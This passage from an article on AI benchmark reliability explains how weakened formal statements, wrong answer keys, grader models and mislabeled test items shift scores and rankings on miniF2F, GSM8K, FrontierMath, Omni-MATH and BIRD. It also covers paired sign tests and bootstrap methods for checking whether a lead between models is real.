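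Every score fell on both the test and validation sets. The models' order didn't change, but some of the gaps between them did. On the original test set, Kimina-Prover solved 17 more problems than Goedel-Prover-SFT, a lead of 7.0 points. Almost all of this lead came from the 146 items that were neither weakened nor unprovable, where Kimina-Prover solved 95 and Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 79. On the 85 weakened items, they solved 64 and 63. After correction to v2s, they solved 49 and 37 of those 85, and Kimina-Prover's overall lead rose to 26 problems, or 10.7 points, so the weakened items had reduced its measured lead by about a third.

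### A reversal of one problem

Another experiment started from competition problems in ordinary language. A translator, such as the Kimina autoformalizer, wrote the Lean statement, a prover tried to prove it, and the researchers compared the result with the original problem. The full-credit score counted every accepted proof, while the strict score gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified statements.

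| Test set, Kimina translator | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek's lead in problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, full credit | 69.7% | 60.2% | 23 |
| Original, strict | 40.2% | 35.2% | 12 |
| Competition version, full credit | 55.7% | 56.1% | −1 |
| Competition version, strict | 52.5% | 52.0% | 1 |

With full credit, DeepSeek-Prover led Kimina-Prover by 9.5 points on the original problems but trailed it by 0.4 points on the competition version. The 0.4-point gap is one problem in 244, and DeepSeek-Prover led again under strict scoring. Ospanov and colleagues also report results for a second translator, Herald, and for the validation set. Two translators, two sets and two scoring rules give eight comparisons of these provers on the competition version, and DeepSeek-Prover led in seven of them. The one reversal is therefore poor evidence that Kimina-Prover is better.

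On the original problems, strict scoring cuts DeepSeek-Prover's lead from 23 problems to 12, so nearly half of that lead came from excessively simplified statements. The competition version is harder to translate. Lean experts accepted 90.6% of the Kimina translator's statements for the original test set but only 75.4% for the competition version. A bad translation can stop either prover from earning credit, which also narrows the gap between them.

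Newer systems have superseded all five provers, but the miniF2F-v2 results are still useful because they include separate scores for the weakened and repaired items, which few audits publish.

### Why correction reordered GSM8K but not FrontierMath

Correcting GSM8K changed the ranking of models much more. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest after the revision.

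GSM8K is easy for current models, so their true scores are close together and a small distortion can change many rankings. How a model writes its answer can also determine whether it passes a flawed question. A model that always writes "$7.00" where the grader accepts only "$7" fails every question with this fault, while another model may fail none of them. Of the first 100 questions, 30 were invalid, and grading faults were by far the most common kind. The earlier audit labeled only 88 of 997 questions as flawed, so its labels probably leave out many of the grader's mistakes.

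Here is a made-up example with 909 valid questions and 88 flawed ones:

| Model | Valid questions passed | Flawed questions passed | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 882 (97%) | 20 | 90.5% |
| B | 864 (95%) | 60 | 92.7% |

Model A is better at arithmetic, but model B ranks higher because its answers suit the grader.

Wrong answer keys can also inflate the score of a model that has learned them. One reward model in Land and Bikel's audit may have done so, since it matched the flagged keys at a rate 40 percentage points higher than similar models did. If 4% of a benchmark's items had wrong keys, an advantage of that size on those items would raise the model's score by 1.6 points relative to the others.

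FrontierMath had far more errors, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems. But the model rankings remained "broadly similar", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts.

The kind of error explains much of the difference. Nearly every model fails a FrontierMath problem with a wrong answer key, because the answers are so hard to guess. Formatting also matters less on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model submits a Python function that returns the answer, so a program can compare values instead of searching a sentence for a number. Digital Applied suggests that rankings stay the same if errors affect all models proportionally. This agrees with the formula if "proportionally" means that each model loses the same fraction of the credit it deserves. Rankings would also stay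 the same if every model lost the same number of points.

But the gaps between models can change a lot even when their ranking doesn't. On Tier 4, Google's AI co-mathematician led GPT-5.5 by about 13 points before the corrections and by 3 points after them. If the errors had only made problems impossible to pass, correcting them should have widened the lead to about 20 points, though chance could account for much of this discrepancy on such a small set.

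Small corrections can also help some models and not others. When Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, only OpenAI models' scores rose. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 each gained credit for both problems, about 4 points. That could have put them ahead of a close rival whose score did not change.

### When the choice of grader changes the order

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether a response matches the answer key, and changing this grader can change the models' ranking even if the questions stay the same. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for comparing final answers, because the problem needed an image, asked for a proof or an estimate, or was unusable. The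 remaining 4,181 problems form the main part of their revised benchmark, Omni-MATH-2.

Five models answered these problems. Omni-Judge, a small model trained for this benchmark, and the more capable GPT-5 mini both graded the same responses.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
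| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Changing the grader moves Gemini 3 Pro from third place, practically level with GPT-5, to first. With either grader, the 95% confidence intervals of the top two models do not overlap. These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of benchmark problems, so they do not reflect the grader's unreliability.

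Omni-Judge often failed to recognize equivalent answers. In a problem about the height of a cone, it marked (3 + √93)/6 wrong, although the answer key gave the equal expression 1/2 + √93/6. The graders differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge gave Gemini a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi a score 3.9 points higher.

Two mathematicians read 100 of the 338 GPT-5 responses on which Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed. Excluding cases where the problem or its answer key was faulty, they found Omni-Judge wrong 96.4% of the time. Switching graders changed GPT-5's score by only about one point because many of the errors cancelled out. The figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 responses that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's responses, so Gemini's first place depends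 on the assumption that GPT-5 mini grades Gemini's responses as reliably.

A better grader can still mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is faulty. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2, for which mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to follow the key. Of the 100 disagreements, 14 involved a faulty problem or key, even though Ballon and colleagues had cleaned the problem statements.

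The excluded problems could also favor models that guess over models that say a question can't be answered. Of the 61 problems that originally had an image, GPT-5 answered 28 by saying that it lacked the necessary information, and GPT-5 mini marked all 28 answers wrong. A model that guessed what the missing image showed might have been marked right.

### Wrong labels in larger comparisons

Researchers saw this problem in image recognition before current language models existed. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets for images, text and audio. They estimated an error rate of at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

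"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports that on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabeled examples increased by 6%. The smaller model must therefore do better on those examples when they are scored with corrected labels. A likely reason is that the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the test labels, and the larger model learns more of them. It would then score higher on the original test labels by repeating those mistakes.

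Results for a recent image benchmark show a smaller effect on rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that earlier models had failed to classify. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5% on the images that came from ImageNet. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. About 5% of the 5,253 pairs, or roughly 260, therefore switched.

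Correcting labels can also change conclusions about a group of models. The same researchers compared the accuracy of 22 image-text models on ImageNet-Hard with what their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. The models did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels, but 2.1 points better with the corrected ones. Anyone using the original labels would have concluded that this type of model does unusually badly on hard images.

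Rankings changed much more in text-to-SQL, where a system turns a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) corrected part of the BIRD benchmark and reevaluated the systems on its leaderboard. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and systems moved up or down by as many as nine places. Every score rose on FrontierMath, but some systems' scores fell on BIRD, so the original errors must have given those systems credit they didn't deserve.

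### Checking whether a lead is real

To compare two models fairly, researchers should give them the same items with the same settings and record which items each one passes. Items that both pass or both fail don't help determine which model is better, so a paired comparison counts only the items that one model passes and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passes such an item. The sign test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance.

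Suppose models A and B attempt 500 items, and an audit flags 40 of them as suspect:

| Items | Number | Only A passes | Only B passes | A's lead in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 500 | 40 | 22 | 3.6 |
| Suspect | 40 | 17 | 4 | 32.5 |
| All others | 460 | 23 | 18 | 1.1 |

On the full set, A leads by 18 items. The standard error of this lead is about 1.6 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 18 items only about 3% of the time. If the two scores were around 60% and came from separate sets of 500 items, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the same lead would be much less convincing.

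Without the suspect items, A still ranks first, but its lead is only 5 items. Equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. Most of the evidence that A was better came from items that may be flawed. Removing 40 items at random would have reduced the lead by only one or two items on average.

Checking whether suspect items affect a comparison between two models needs only the existing results for each item, not new runs. Items that both models fail don't affect the gap between their scores, whatever is wrong with those items. But repairing such an item can change the gap, because one model may solve the repaired version and the other may not. The 12 corrected problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 could have changed the gap between two models by up to 12 problems. Benchmark makers should therefore report scores on both the original and corrected versions, and list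 the items that changed.

Removing suspect items can also change the mix of topics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 overall and gives it a record score on mathematics, but ranks it below Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Removing mostly mathematics items from a mixed benchmark could therefore put Fable 5.1 ahead even if every removed item were sound. Researchers can test for this by removing the same number of unflagged items from the same topics and checking whether the ranking changes as much.

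When comparing more than two models, researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the ranking. They repeatedly draw a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and rank the models on each set. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this method to the SWE-bench leaderboard of February 2026. Each of the top two models places between 1st and 6th in at least 80% of the redrawn rankings. For the two models tied for 9th, the range is 5th to 21st. Thirteen models form a leading group that the tasks cannot clearly separate.

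The bootstrap treats every task as valid, so it has to be repeated without the suspect tasks. It also doesn't measure variation between runs of the same model. Estimating that variation requires running the model several times.

A small benchmark often can't settle a close comparison, even if none of its items are flawed. If two models get different results on about 12% of the items, as A and B do, it takes about 1,200 items for a 2-point lead to be twice its standard error, and the miniF2F test set has only 244.
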